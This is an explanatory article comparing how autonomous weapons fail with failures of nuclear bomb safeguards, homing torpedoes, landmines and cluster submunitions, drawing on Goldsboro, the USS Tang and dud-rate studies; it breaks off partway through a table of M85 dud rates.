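# How autonomous weapons fail: malfunction, friendly fire and misidentification compared with other weapons and safety-critical systems

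## Kinds of failure and the terms used to describe them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Engineers have automated parts of this process since the Second World War, when navies began to use torpedoes that homed on the sound of a ship's propellers. These weapons can break down like other machines, but they can also attack the wrong target when every part is working.

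Armed forces have disclosed few failures of fully autonomous weapons, so most of the evidence on how these weapons fail comes from older automated weapons, weapons that people aim, and civilian machines such as airliners and driverless cars. Comparing cases from such different fields requires shared terms.

### Who selects the target

The definition above comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense policy usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects for attack. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence, so a stationary gun with 1970s electronics qualifies if it can pick out an incoming missile and fire by itself. A drone that flies a thousand kilometers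 by itself to coordinates typed in by an officer does not qualify, because the officer selected the target.

A human-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop. The Department of Defense uses the term "operator-supervised" and expects the operator to be able to break off an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even after a failure. Many such weapons defend ships and bases against missiles, and an attack may leave the crew only seconds to respond. The same term applies whether the operator has four seconds to object or four minutes, although the job is very different.

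A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the munition. The department includes fire-and-forget missiles in this class, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is within the seeker's reach when it switches on. An operator may also select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a category as broad as every tank of a certain model.

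That boundary is hard to apply in practice. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether an operator selected those targets. Classification also depends on a weapon's settings and its operators' orders. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator approves each attack. Israel's Harpy drone has attacked radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s, so it arguably met the American definition about two decades before the Pentagon wrote it.

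States have not agreed on an international definition, and the American one may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. In the week of the deadline, a *Washington Examiner* commentary, *Trump’s AI mandate*, still treated the content of the update as undecided. Two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argue in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition should also cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. This makes sense for the study of failures, because a mistake in shared software can misdirect every weapon that depends on it. Such a mistake is a common-cause failure, meaning a single fault that defeats several machines or safeguards together.

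### One engagement, from detection to abort

A missile battery that guards an airfield, for example, detects attackers by sending out radar pulses and picking up their echoes. Detection can fail because hills or jamming hide a real attacker, or because birds or decoys produce echoes where there is no attacker. The computer then joins successive echoes into a track and uses it to predict the object's next position. The software can swap the tracks of two aircraft when they cross, and a small timing error moves the predicted position away from the real one.

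The software then classifies the object. It compares the object's speed, height and path, or a camera image of it, with stored descriptions or with patterns learned from examples, and assigns it to a class such as aircraft or cruise missile. Misidentification occurs at this step, when the software assigns the object to the wrong class. Software that learns from examples can learn the wrong pattern. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives the example of image software that should learn to recognize tanks but instead learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the training pictures with tanks happened to be taken in different weather from those without. The story behind the example may be apocryphal, but such software would pass any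 test on similar pictures and fail when the weather changed.

The battery then checks the object's identity, usually with a radio query. The decision to engage follows, based on whether the object is hostile, whether it is inside the area where the battery may fire, and which of several threats comes first. In an autonomous weapon, software applies rules that people wrote beforehand, though a person has a limited time to object if the weapon is supervised. The rules may be too broad, or someone may have entered the wrong zone. The operator may also accept the machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

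A missile can stay on its rail when commanded to fire, or launch without a command. In flight, its seeker can lose the target and lock onto another object, or a fin can stick. The last step is abort, in which an operator or the weapon's own software breaks off the attack. An abort command is useless if jamming blocks the radio link, or if the missile arrives in eight seconds and the operator needs ten to understand the mistake.

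An error at one step in this sequence carries through to the later ones. If the software misclassifies a friendly jet as a missile, accurate tracking and guidance make the pilot's death more likely. A later step can catch an earlier error only if it uses different information, which is why the identity check is so important.

### Identification friend or foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF) works like a radio password. An interrogator at the radar sends a coded query toward the unknown aircraft, and a transponder on board sends back a coded reply. The interrogator decodes the reply, confirms that it fits the current key, and matches its direction and distance to the radar track. The operator's display then marks the track as friendly.

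A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the key to fake one. Silence is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. A friendly aircraft may also fail to reply because its transponder has broken, its crew loaded yesterday's key, or its wing blocks the antenna in a turn. A fault in the interrogator can make every aircraft seem silent. Airliners reply to civil queries but not to encrypted military ones, and most soldiers and ground vehicles carry no transponder. Repeating the query helps when a wing blocked the antenna, but not when the key is wrong.

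Silence is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when more friendly aircraft are nearby. Let *h* hostile and *f* friendly aircraft pass the battery, and assume that a share *q* of the friendly aircraft and all of the hostile ones fail to answer. The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is then *h* / (*h* + *qf*). If *q* is 5 percent and there are 200 friendly aircraft, the chance is 1 in 2 with 10 hostile aircraft and 1 in 11 with one. A rule of firing on silent aircraft would therefore be most dangerous to friendly crews when few hostile aircraft are flying.

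### False alarms and misses

Classification software commonly gives each object a score and treats any object above a threshold as a target. A false alarm is a friendly or harmless object that scores above the threshold, and a miss is a real attacker that scores below it. Suppose friendly aircraft score 40 on average and hostile missiles 60, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The curves overlap, so no threshold can separate all the aircraft from all the missiles.

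| Threshold | Friendly aircraft classed as missiles (false alarms) | Missiles classed as friendly (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 2% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 60 | 2% | 50% |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information, either from a more accurate sensor or from a second sensor whose errors have different causes. A single accuracy figure for a weapon is therefore of little use without both error rates.

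The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the harm each can cause. One miss can sink a ship, and one false alarm under a busy air route can kill hundreds of passengers. The Department of Defense acknowledges this tension in its definition of failure. It explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." The definition does not give a number for "acceptable."

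### Sorting the failures

The usual terms describe different aspects of a failure, so several can apply to one event. Malfunction refers to a cause, the failure of hardware or software to work as designed. Misidentification refers to the step that went wrong, and friendly fire, or fratricide, refers to the victim. If an air defense battery shoots down a friendly jet because its software classified the jet as a missile, the event is friendly fire caused by misidentification. It may involve no malfunction if the jet's speed and path fit the stored description of a missile.

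A weapon can also work correctly and still hit the wrong target, because its instructions were wrong or because the surroundings changed after they were given. If an officer enters the coordinates of a friendly unit, a missile with no faults will hit that unit. UNIDIR describes a hypothetical weapon that is permitted to attack any unidentified moving vehicle, in an area where an ambulance or a bus full of civilians then appears. The weapon could attack either vehicle while operating exactly as instructed.

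A weapon's failure to fire when needed is easy to overlook because the enemy causes the resulting deaths. The Pentagon's term "failure" covers such cases, since the system did not perform as its designers intended. The term "unintended engagement" applies only when a weapon strikes people or things that its commanders and operators never meant to target, so a count of unintended engagements leaves out failures to fire.

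The Department of Defense also counts enemy action as a cause of failure, including jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and tampering with the supply chain. In a letter to the defense secretary about the pending update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the possibility that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded American weapon into harming allies or civilians, so that the host country would restrict US access to its bases or airspace. He cited no case, and investigators might struggle to tell such an attack from an ordinary malfunction.

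### Accidents and unlawful attacks

Weapons are meant to do harm, so harm alone does not make an accident. UNIDIR reserves the word for failures in which an autonomous weapon harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. An unlawful attack need not involve any failure. If a commander knowingly sends a drone against a hospital that serves no military purpose, and the drone hits it, the commander has committed a crime even though the weapon worked as intended. An accident can also fall largely outside the law of war, as when a missile kills a pilot on its own side. Some cases fall between these two. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it cannot tell tractors from army trucks may not intend to kill any farmers, but may still have launched an indiscriminate attack. The dispute over the "responsibility gap" is about whether anyone can fairly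 be held responsible for every such harm.

UNIDIR argued that diplomats had concentrated on breaches of the law and neglected accidents. Its paper uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which concerns systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways operators cannot see, and tightly coupled, so that one step follows another too fast for people to intervene. In such systems, small failures will occasionally combine into a large one, however careful the staff. UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to meet both conditions, and expects machine learning to increase the risk because even the people who run such a system do not fully understand what it has learned. Engineers usually respond by adding backup devices, but these create new interactions and can tempt operators into taking more risk. Safety also competes with other aims. For example, a commander who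 wants to preserve surprise may prefer radio silence to a link through which an operator could watch the weapon and shut it down.

A rival school, high reliability theory, draws on aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where training and a constant preoccupation with failure keep accidents rare despite great hazards. UNIDIR reasonably doubts that these habits carry over to machines that operate away from people, since the theory depends on staff on the spot who notice surprises and respond to them. But UNIDIR was arguing by analogy from reactors, space shuttles and autopilots, at a time when few if any autonomous weapons were in service. Calling accidents "inevitable" also does not specify how often they will happen, and could describe a weapon with one accident in ten engagements or one in ten thousand.

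### Why the public record is thin

Outsiders cannot work out such rates, partly because of secrecy. DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review. Just Security did not find any report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, or any official denial. Armed forces have a motive for silence because a public account of how a weapon fails would help an enemy make it fail.

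Deployments are also few, and observers disagree about which ones count. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, being used in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its maker, STM, disputes that. The CSIS analysts write in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, and in another that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service writes in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it knows of no public evidence that the Pentagon uses any of the most capable general-purpose AI models inside an autonomous weapon.

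The weapon itself often destroys the physical evidence. A loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that searches an area and dives on a target, destroys its own camera and computer when it explodes. If the radio link was down, there may be no other copy of the footage, and the wreckage often lies on ground that the enemy holds. Investigators can usually establish what the drone hit, but they may never learn how its software classified the object. Without that information, they may be unable to tell whether the cause was a malfunction, a misidentification or an accurate strike on the wrong coordinates.

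## Nuclear weapon accidents and the design of safeguards

Investigators have had far better evidence on nuclear weapon accidents than on failures of autonomous weapons, although nuclear bombs do not select targets. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) counts 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, so engineers could often recover the bombs, check which switches had moved and work out how close each had come to detonating.

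### Goldsboro, 1961

Around midnight on January 23, 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs was refueling over the Atlantic when the tanker's crew saw fuel leaking from its right wing. The bomber was on airborne alert, a program that kept armed aircraft aloft so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole fleet on the ground. The leak became a rupture that drained 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes, according to *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961). The pilot lost control as he prepared to land near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up in the air. Five of the eight crew members survived.

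Each bomb was a Mark 39, with a yield of almost four megatons, and several things had to happen before it could explode. In a deliberate attack, the crew would set two switches in the aircraft, which sent a 28-volt signal to an arm/safe switch inside the bomb. They would also pull a lanyard to remove the safing pins that held the bomb's arming rods in place. As the bomb dropped, the rods slid out and started a small generator, which activated a low-voltage battery and started a 42-second timer. A pressure switch closed once the bomb had fallen far enough. If the arm/safe switch was set to "arm," current could then pass through it and connect the firing circuit to a high-voltage battery, which the timer activated when it ran out. A crush switch in the nose set off the bomb on impact.

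Nobody had armed the bombs at Goldsboro, but when the aircraft broke up, a lanyard running from the pilots' compartment to the bomb bay pulled the pins out of both. The pinholes in the first bomb were undamaged, so Bickelman inferred that its pins had slid out much as they would in a normal release.

| Component | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
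| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | Indicator moved to "arm," but the contacts never closed |

Bomb 2 hit the ground before its timer finished, so it could not have exploded whatever position its arm/safe switch was in. The impact had turned the switch's indicator and wrecked the contacts behind it. Bomb 1 came down under its parachute and buried its nose 18 inches in the soil. Only its arm/safe switch kept current from the firing circuit. A second safety switch further along also stayed open, but only because it took its current through the first.

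Bickelman, of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bomb's electrical parts, concluded that Sandia's components had performed as expected. Eight years later Parker Jones, also of Sandia, judged the bomb unfit for airborne alert. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) that his memo listed four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air and the aircraft's breakup defeated two more, which left a single low-voltage switch. Jones thought that a short circuit during the breakup could plausibly have moved that switch to "arm." Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that Jones also knew of bombs that had flown with the switch already in that position because of shorted wires or human error. Jones had the better argument, because although the switch held, a stray 28-volt current could have moved it, and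 the aircraft's wiring carried 28 volts.

A year before the Goldsboro crash, engineers had approved a better switch that also kept the low-voltage battery from starting, but the Air Force had not yet installed it in either bomb. A few weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with the new switch in its bombs. The battery in one bomb started anyway, probably because a damaged cable let the generator's pulse bypass the switch.

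### The always/never requirement

The Goldsboro bombs were more dangerous in a crash than earlier ones because their designers had sealed the nuclear material inside. With earlier bombs, crews kept the material in a separate capsule until shortly before use, so a crash could at worst set off the conventional explosive. Sealed weapons were ready at once, which the military wanted in case of a surprise attack. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a 1958 paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor," partly because a weapon needed four separate control mechanisms to detonate. Goldsboro showed that one accident could defeat several such mechanisms at once.

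A nuclear weapon must always work when called upon and never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human error or malice. Engineers call this requirement always/never, and Sandia National Laboratories' documentary *Always/Never* is named after it. The two halves of the requirement conflict. Suppose designers put three switches in a row. An accidental detonation then requires all three to close by mistake, which is much less likely than one doing so. But if each switch sticks open once in 1,000 times when a crew arms the bomb, about 3 bombs in 1,000 will be duds.

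This is another form of the trade-off between false alarms and misses, and the armed forces tended to worry more about duds. In the late 1950s Sandia proposed a device for missile warheads that would block arming until it sensed the conditions of a real launch. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable, according to Weaver. Sandia's engineers called such devices "goofproofers," and Air Force officers told them that the service had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

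Two later crashes brought the problem to public attention. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Another bomb lay in the sea until April. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed and burned near Thule Air Base in Greenland, and the fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The United States ended airborne alert the next day. This reduced the number of accidents, while a better switch could only make a nuclear detonation less likely once an accident had begun.

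### The numerical criteria of 1968

Officials had argued for years over how small the risk should be. Weaver describes an early Pentagon study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed annual risk limits of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. It was unclear whether other figures applied to one weapon or all of them, and to one year or a weapon's lifetime. The difference is large, since a risk of one in a million per weapon per year adds up to 3 percent per year across 30,000 weapons.

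Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, fixed the terms in a letter that Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates to March 14, 1968, less than two months after Thule. Walske set three limits:

- In normal storage and operation, before a weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
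- In an abnormal environment such as a fire or crash, also before the pre-arm signal, the chance may not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million.

The limit for abnormal environments assumes an accident has happened, so designers cannot meet it by arguing that bombers rarely crash. The first two limits apply only until the pre-arm signal arrives. That suits a bomb, which spends years in storage and perhaps a minute falling toward its target. An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong object after its crew has deliberately activated it, and Walske set no comparable limit for that period.

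Nobody could confirm the figures by counting accidents. If the true chance of detonation were 9 percent per accident, 32 accidents would still pass without a detonation about one time in 20. The actual record is even weaker evidence, because many of those accidents involved early bombs with the nuclear capsule removed. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance was no higher than one in a million per accident, engineers would need about three million test accidents without a detonation. Sandia's safety engineers therefore stopped relying on calculated odds alone and tried to design weapons whose behavior in a fire or crash they could predict.

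### Strong links and weak links

The engineers began by testing how existing parts behaved in fires and crashes. Earlier analysts had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. In the tests, circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Within two years they had a new approach, which they called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

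In this design, the parts that can start a nuclear explosion sit inside an exclusion region, a volume enclosed by a strong barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A perfect barrier would make the weapon useless, so the barrier has a gate called a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that works like a combination lock. It opens only for its unique signal, a set pattern that often has 24 steps, each of which is one of two kinds. In most strong links, one wrong step jams the lock, and further signals cannot open it. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a Sandia report, defines the signal's purpose as the unambiguous communication of intent to detonate. The 28 volts that moved the Goldsboro switch were ambiguous because they could come from either a crew member or a broken wire.

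Twenty-four two-way steps allow nearly 17 million patterns, so a random sequence would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of opening the lock. But electrical faults are not random. A loose wire might make and break contact in a steady rhythm, so engineers choose patterns that such faults are unlikely to produce.

A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier, so designers also use weak links, which are parts that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that are built to fail early. One example is a capacitor with a low melting point. In a fuel fire, the capacitor melts while the barrier and the strong links still hold, and the weapon can no longer detonate. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, calls this assured safety, meaning that the barrier holds until the weapon is irreversibly inoperable. Engineers do not need to predict the exact fire, as long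 as the weak link always fails first. They try to place it next to the strong link so that both get equally hot. Plummer and Greenwood concede that in the first generation the capacitor was not always close enough, and that a local hot spot could have damaged the strong link before the capacitor failed.

Weapons typically have two strong links in series, each with its own pattern. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares them to vault doors, one electrical and the other magnetic. If each strong link and its weak link failed together in one accident in 1,000, two such pairs would meet Walske's limit of one in a million, provided the pairs failed independently.

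### Redundancy and common causes

That condition matters more than the quality of the individual parts. Suppose that a weapon has three safeguards and that each fails in one accident in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same accident is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Now suppose that one accident in 100,000 also includes an event that defeats all three safeguards together, such as a fire that reaches every one of them. With *c* for the chance of this common cause and *p* for the chance that each safeguard fails separately, the total is

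*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*³ ≈ 0.00001 + 0.000000001,

or about 1 in 100,000. The weapon is 10,000 times more dangerous than the multiplication suggested.

This total would barely change if designers added a fourth safeguard of the same quality that the common cause also defeated, or if they made each safeguard ten times less likely to fail independently. To reduce the risk, they have to make the common cause rarer or find a safeguard that survives it. Tests of single safeguards are unlikely to expose the problem, because in 100,000 accidents each safeguard would fail about 100 times for reasons of its own and only once from the common cause.

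The aircraft's breakup was the common cause of the safeguard failures at Goldsboro. It pulled the pins, and the bomb's fall ran the timer and closed the pressure switch just as a real attack would have. The safeguards all depended on the assumption that a bomb leaves its aircraft only when the crew releases it, even though they looked separate on a wiring diagram. Donnell's requirements call for at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions. Designers also build the two strong links on different principles, but Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the links are not always fully independent, because space inside a weapon is tight and few kinds of weak link are acceptable.

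The new design spread slowly. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to officials that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. He met mostly "delaying actions," according to Stevens's history, which the National Security Archive obtained. Around 1990 only about half of the American stockpile had the new safety system.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

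Scholars disagree about whether any organization can run nuclear weapons for decades without a catastrophe. Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, an indicator light made it appear closed, and closed valves elsewhere blocked the backup cooling water. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling place contradictory demands on an organization. Complexity produces unexpected interactions, which require people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling produces fast processes, which require strict obedience to central rules. He thought that no organization could do both, and that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, later applied the theory to autonomous weapons.

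High reliability theory grew out of research at Berkeley by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others, who observed air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews at work. They found organizations that seemed to meet both of Perrow's demands. A carrier runs on strict rank in quiet periods, but during flight operations authority passes to whoever has the relevant knowledge, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found it, and the next day they commended him for speaking up.

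Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear operations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favored the Berkeley school's high reliability theory. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and its bomber command had strict discipline, constant training and many backup systems. If that theory was right, the archives should have contained clear signs of learning and few serious close calls. Perrow's theory predicted close calls from odd combinations of events, some of them involving the safeguards.

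Sagan found many such close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the takeoff alarm instead, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors headed for the runway until a car from the command post stopped them. The Thule accident supported Perrow's argument even more strongly. As a check on false alarms, the command kept a B-52 flying near the base's missile-warning radar at all hours, so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. If the burning bomber had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost both at once, as it might in a real attack, so the safeguard itself could have caused a false alarm.

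There was also little sign of learning from accidents. As late as 1988, the bomber command wrote in an official history that its alert operation had been free of incidents until 1966, omitting the Goldsboro accident. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fit the record better. He added that organizations learn poorly from accidents when honest reports threaten careers and reputations.

La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had never promised accident-free organizations and had only described how a few achieved unusually good records. That defense is fair, but it makes the research less reassuring for anyone who wants to field a new and dangerous weapon. Sagan's evidence is ambiguous, because a near miss can support either side. At Volk Field, a chain of small faults almost launched nuclear-armed aircraft, but a person noticed in time. Perrow's theory is also hard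 to test. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that it offers no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, which allows analysts to apply the labels after an accident.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues criticized both schools in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They argue that the Berkeley school confuses reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, which can still be dangerous. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the sensors registered the jolt of the unfolding landing legs as a touchdown and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air, although no part had broken. A weak link is the opposite case, because the capacitor makes the weapon safe by failing. Leveson and her colleagues also doubt that air traffic control refutes Perrow.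 Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for corrections, so the system is not tightly coupled.

They object that Perrow is too pessimistic because he treats redundancy as engineers' main remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, or reduce the complexity and coupling that Perrow takes as given. The nuclear record supports them on this point. Separate capsules ruled out a nuclear explosion in a crash, ending airborne alert kept armed bombers on the ground, and the exclusion region reduced the number of parts on which safety depends. But the military gave up separate capsules to improve readiness, and it adopted the other two measures only after bombs had fallen on North Carolina, Spain and Greenland.

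## Homing torpedoes, mines and submunitions

Torpedoes, mines and cluster submunitions are the oldest precedents for autonomous attack. They attack after the crew has released them, when their own sensor or fuze responds to something nearby, so they raise a different problem from a nuclear bomb, whose safeguards have to keep it from exploding until a crew deliberately arms it. Armed forces have used some of them by the million, so investigators have been able to measure how often they fail.

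### Torpedoes that circled back

On the night of October 24, 1944, the American submarine USS Tang closed in on a Japanese transport that it had crippled earlier in the Taiwan Strait. The crew had just spent about an hour checking the submarine's last two torpedoes, inspecting the gyroscopes and making sure the steering gear moved freely. The first torpedo ran straight. The second swerved left as it came out of the tube, broke the surface and kept turning. The captain ordered emergency speed and tried to steer the submarine out of the torpedo's circle, but the torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. Seventy-eight men died and nine survived. The crew had good reason to trust their torpedoes, since 22 of the 24 they fired on that patrol hit enemy ships, according to the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)*.

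The torpedo that sank the *Tang* was an electric Mark 18, which had no homing system and relied on a gyroscope to hold a fixed course. Nobody knows which part failed, because the torpedo was destroyed when it exploded. *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a U.S. Navy report on the loss, describes a safeguard for the submarine's own crew: a small impeller, turned by water flowing past the torpedo, armed the warhead only after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. The torpedo came back after 20 seconds, having run about 330 yards at 29 knots, so the warhead had been live for eight seconds. The safeguard failed because the impeller measured how far the torpedo had run, not its distance from the submarine, and a torpedo that runs 330 yards around a circle is never much more than 100 yards from where it started.

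An arming distance of 400 yards would probably have saved the Tang, and the torpedo would still have armed before reaching its target about 900 yards away. A torpedo with a wider turning circle would still have come back armed, but designers could not lengthen the distance much further because crews also fired at closer targets. Earlier that night, the Tang had fired at ships only 600 to 700 yards away. The U.S. Navy had evidence that another submarine, USS Tullibee, had sunk itself in the same way seven months earlier. By the time of its report on the Tang, the Navy was developing a device to stop circular runs.

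A device of this kind compares the torpedo's heading with its launch course and, if they differ by more than a set angle, stops the motor or keeps the warhead from firing. It works only if its heading comes from an instrument unaffected by the original fault. If one gyroscope both steers the torpedo and monitors its course, a drifting gyroscope can turn the torpedo around while indicating that it is running straight, which would be a common-cause failure like the one at Goldsboro.

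Homing torpedoes need further limits because they have to turn to follow a target. An acoustic torpedo steers toward propeller noise, which can include the noise of the submarine that fired it. German crews who fired the T5, an acoustic torpedo introduced in 1943, had orders to dive deep or keep silent afterward. Designers later built more of the protection into the weapon. The homing sensor can stay off until the torpedo has run a set distance. A depth limit keeps the torpedo from following a sound above or below a certain level, so one fired at a submerged submarine does not climb toward friendly ships on the surface. A sector limit rules out targets in the direction of the launching vessel. These limits reduce false alarms but increase misses, because they also exclude any enemy at those depths or in that sector.

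### How a mine identifies a target

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on landmines and booby traps, defines a mine by what sets it off, the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle." In the simplest kind, a footstep pushes down a plate, which releases a striker and fires the detonator. Other mines respond to a pull on a tripwire, and some antivehicle mines respond to a change in the magnetic field as a mass of steel passes over.

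In the terms used for a missile battery, a mine goes straight from detection to engagement. It measures one quantity and compares it with one threshold. Small antipersonnel mines commonly need a load of 5 to 15 kilograms to detonate, and a five-year-old child weighs about 18. Raising the threshold to 40 kilograms would spare most young children, but the mine would miss some soldiers who stepped on the edge of the plate, and it would still kill farmers. No threshold can separate soldiers from civilians, because the two groups do not differ in what the mine measures. Buses and army trucks are just as hard to tell apart by weight or magnetism.

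Whether such a device "selects" its target depends partly on how the word is defined, and the Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive on autonomy in weapons. The people who lay a mine select a place, and whoever walks there becomes the target. The protocol is therefore meant to control who can enter. An army may use long-lived antipersonnel mines only inside a marked area, with a fence or similar barrier and soldiers who keep civilians out. It must clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces take over these duties. If an enemy attack drives the soldiers away, they are excused from guarding the area until they can return, even though the mines stay active and nobody is left to warn civilians.

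### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

The protocol requires antipersonnel mines to have two mechanisms that stop them working by themselves if they are laid outside marked areas or scattered from a distance by aircraft or artillery. A self-destruction device blows the mine up after a set time. Self-deactivation makes the mine inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion" of a part it needs, such as a battery, and resembles the weak link in a nuclear weapon. Because a battery runs down even if everything else in the mine is broken, self-deactivation can disable the mine when the self-destruction device fails.

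The protocol sets a limit for each stage:

- No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- No more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

For a field of 10,000 mines, this allows 1,000 to remain after a month and 10 to still work after four months. If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the backup has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that remain. The disabled mines still contain explosive, so someone has to clear them.

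The figures are requirements for design and construction, but the protocol requires no test or inspection to confirm that a mine meets them. They also do not apply to antivehicle mines. Antivehicle mines scattered from a distance must have a self-destruction or similar device, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible," and the protocol sets no numerical limit for them. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines altogether for the states that join it.

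### Dud rates in tests and in combat

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets. Most bomblets have only a simple fuze that fires on impact. A bomblet that fails to explode, known as a dud, is in effect an unmapped mine and may go off when a farmer or a child picks it up.

Some manufacturers claim that 2 to 5 percent of submunitions become duds, while mine clearance specialists have often reported 10 to 30 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024). Norwegian People's Aid puts the rate for two common American types, the M42 and M46, at 20 percent or more, based on its own clearance work (*NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*).

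The most detailed evidence concerns the M85, an Israeli bomblet that governments widely regarded as the most reliable of its kind. It has an impact fuze and a backup self-destruct device that sets off the charge after a delay. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared the bomblet's record in trials with its record in two wars.

| Source of the figure | M85 dud rate |
|---|---|
| British planning assumption, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
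| British trial in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian trial, 2006 | 1.11% |
| Recollection of a Norwegian disposal expert, Iraq, 2003 | 4–8% |
| Three strike sites in Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

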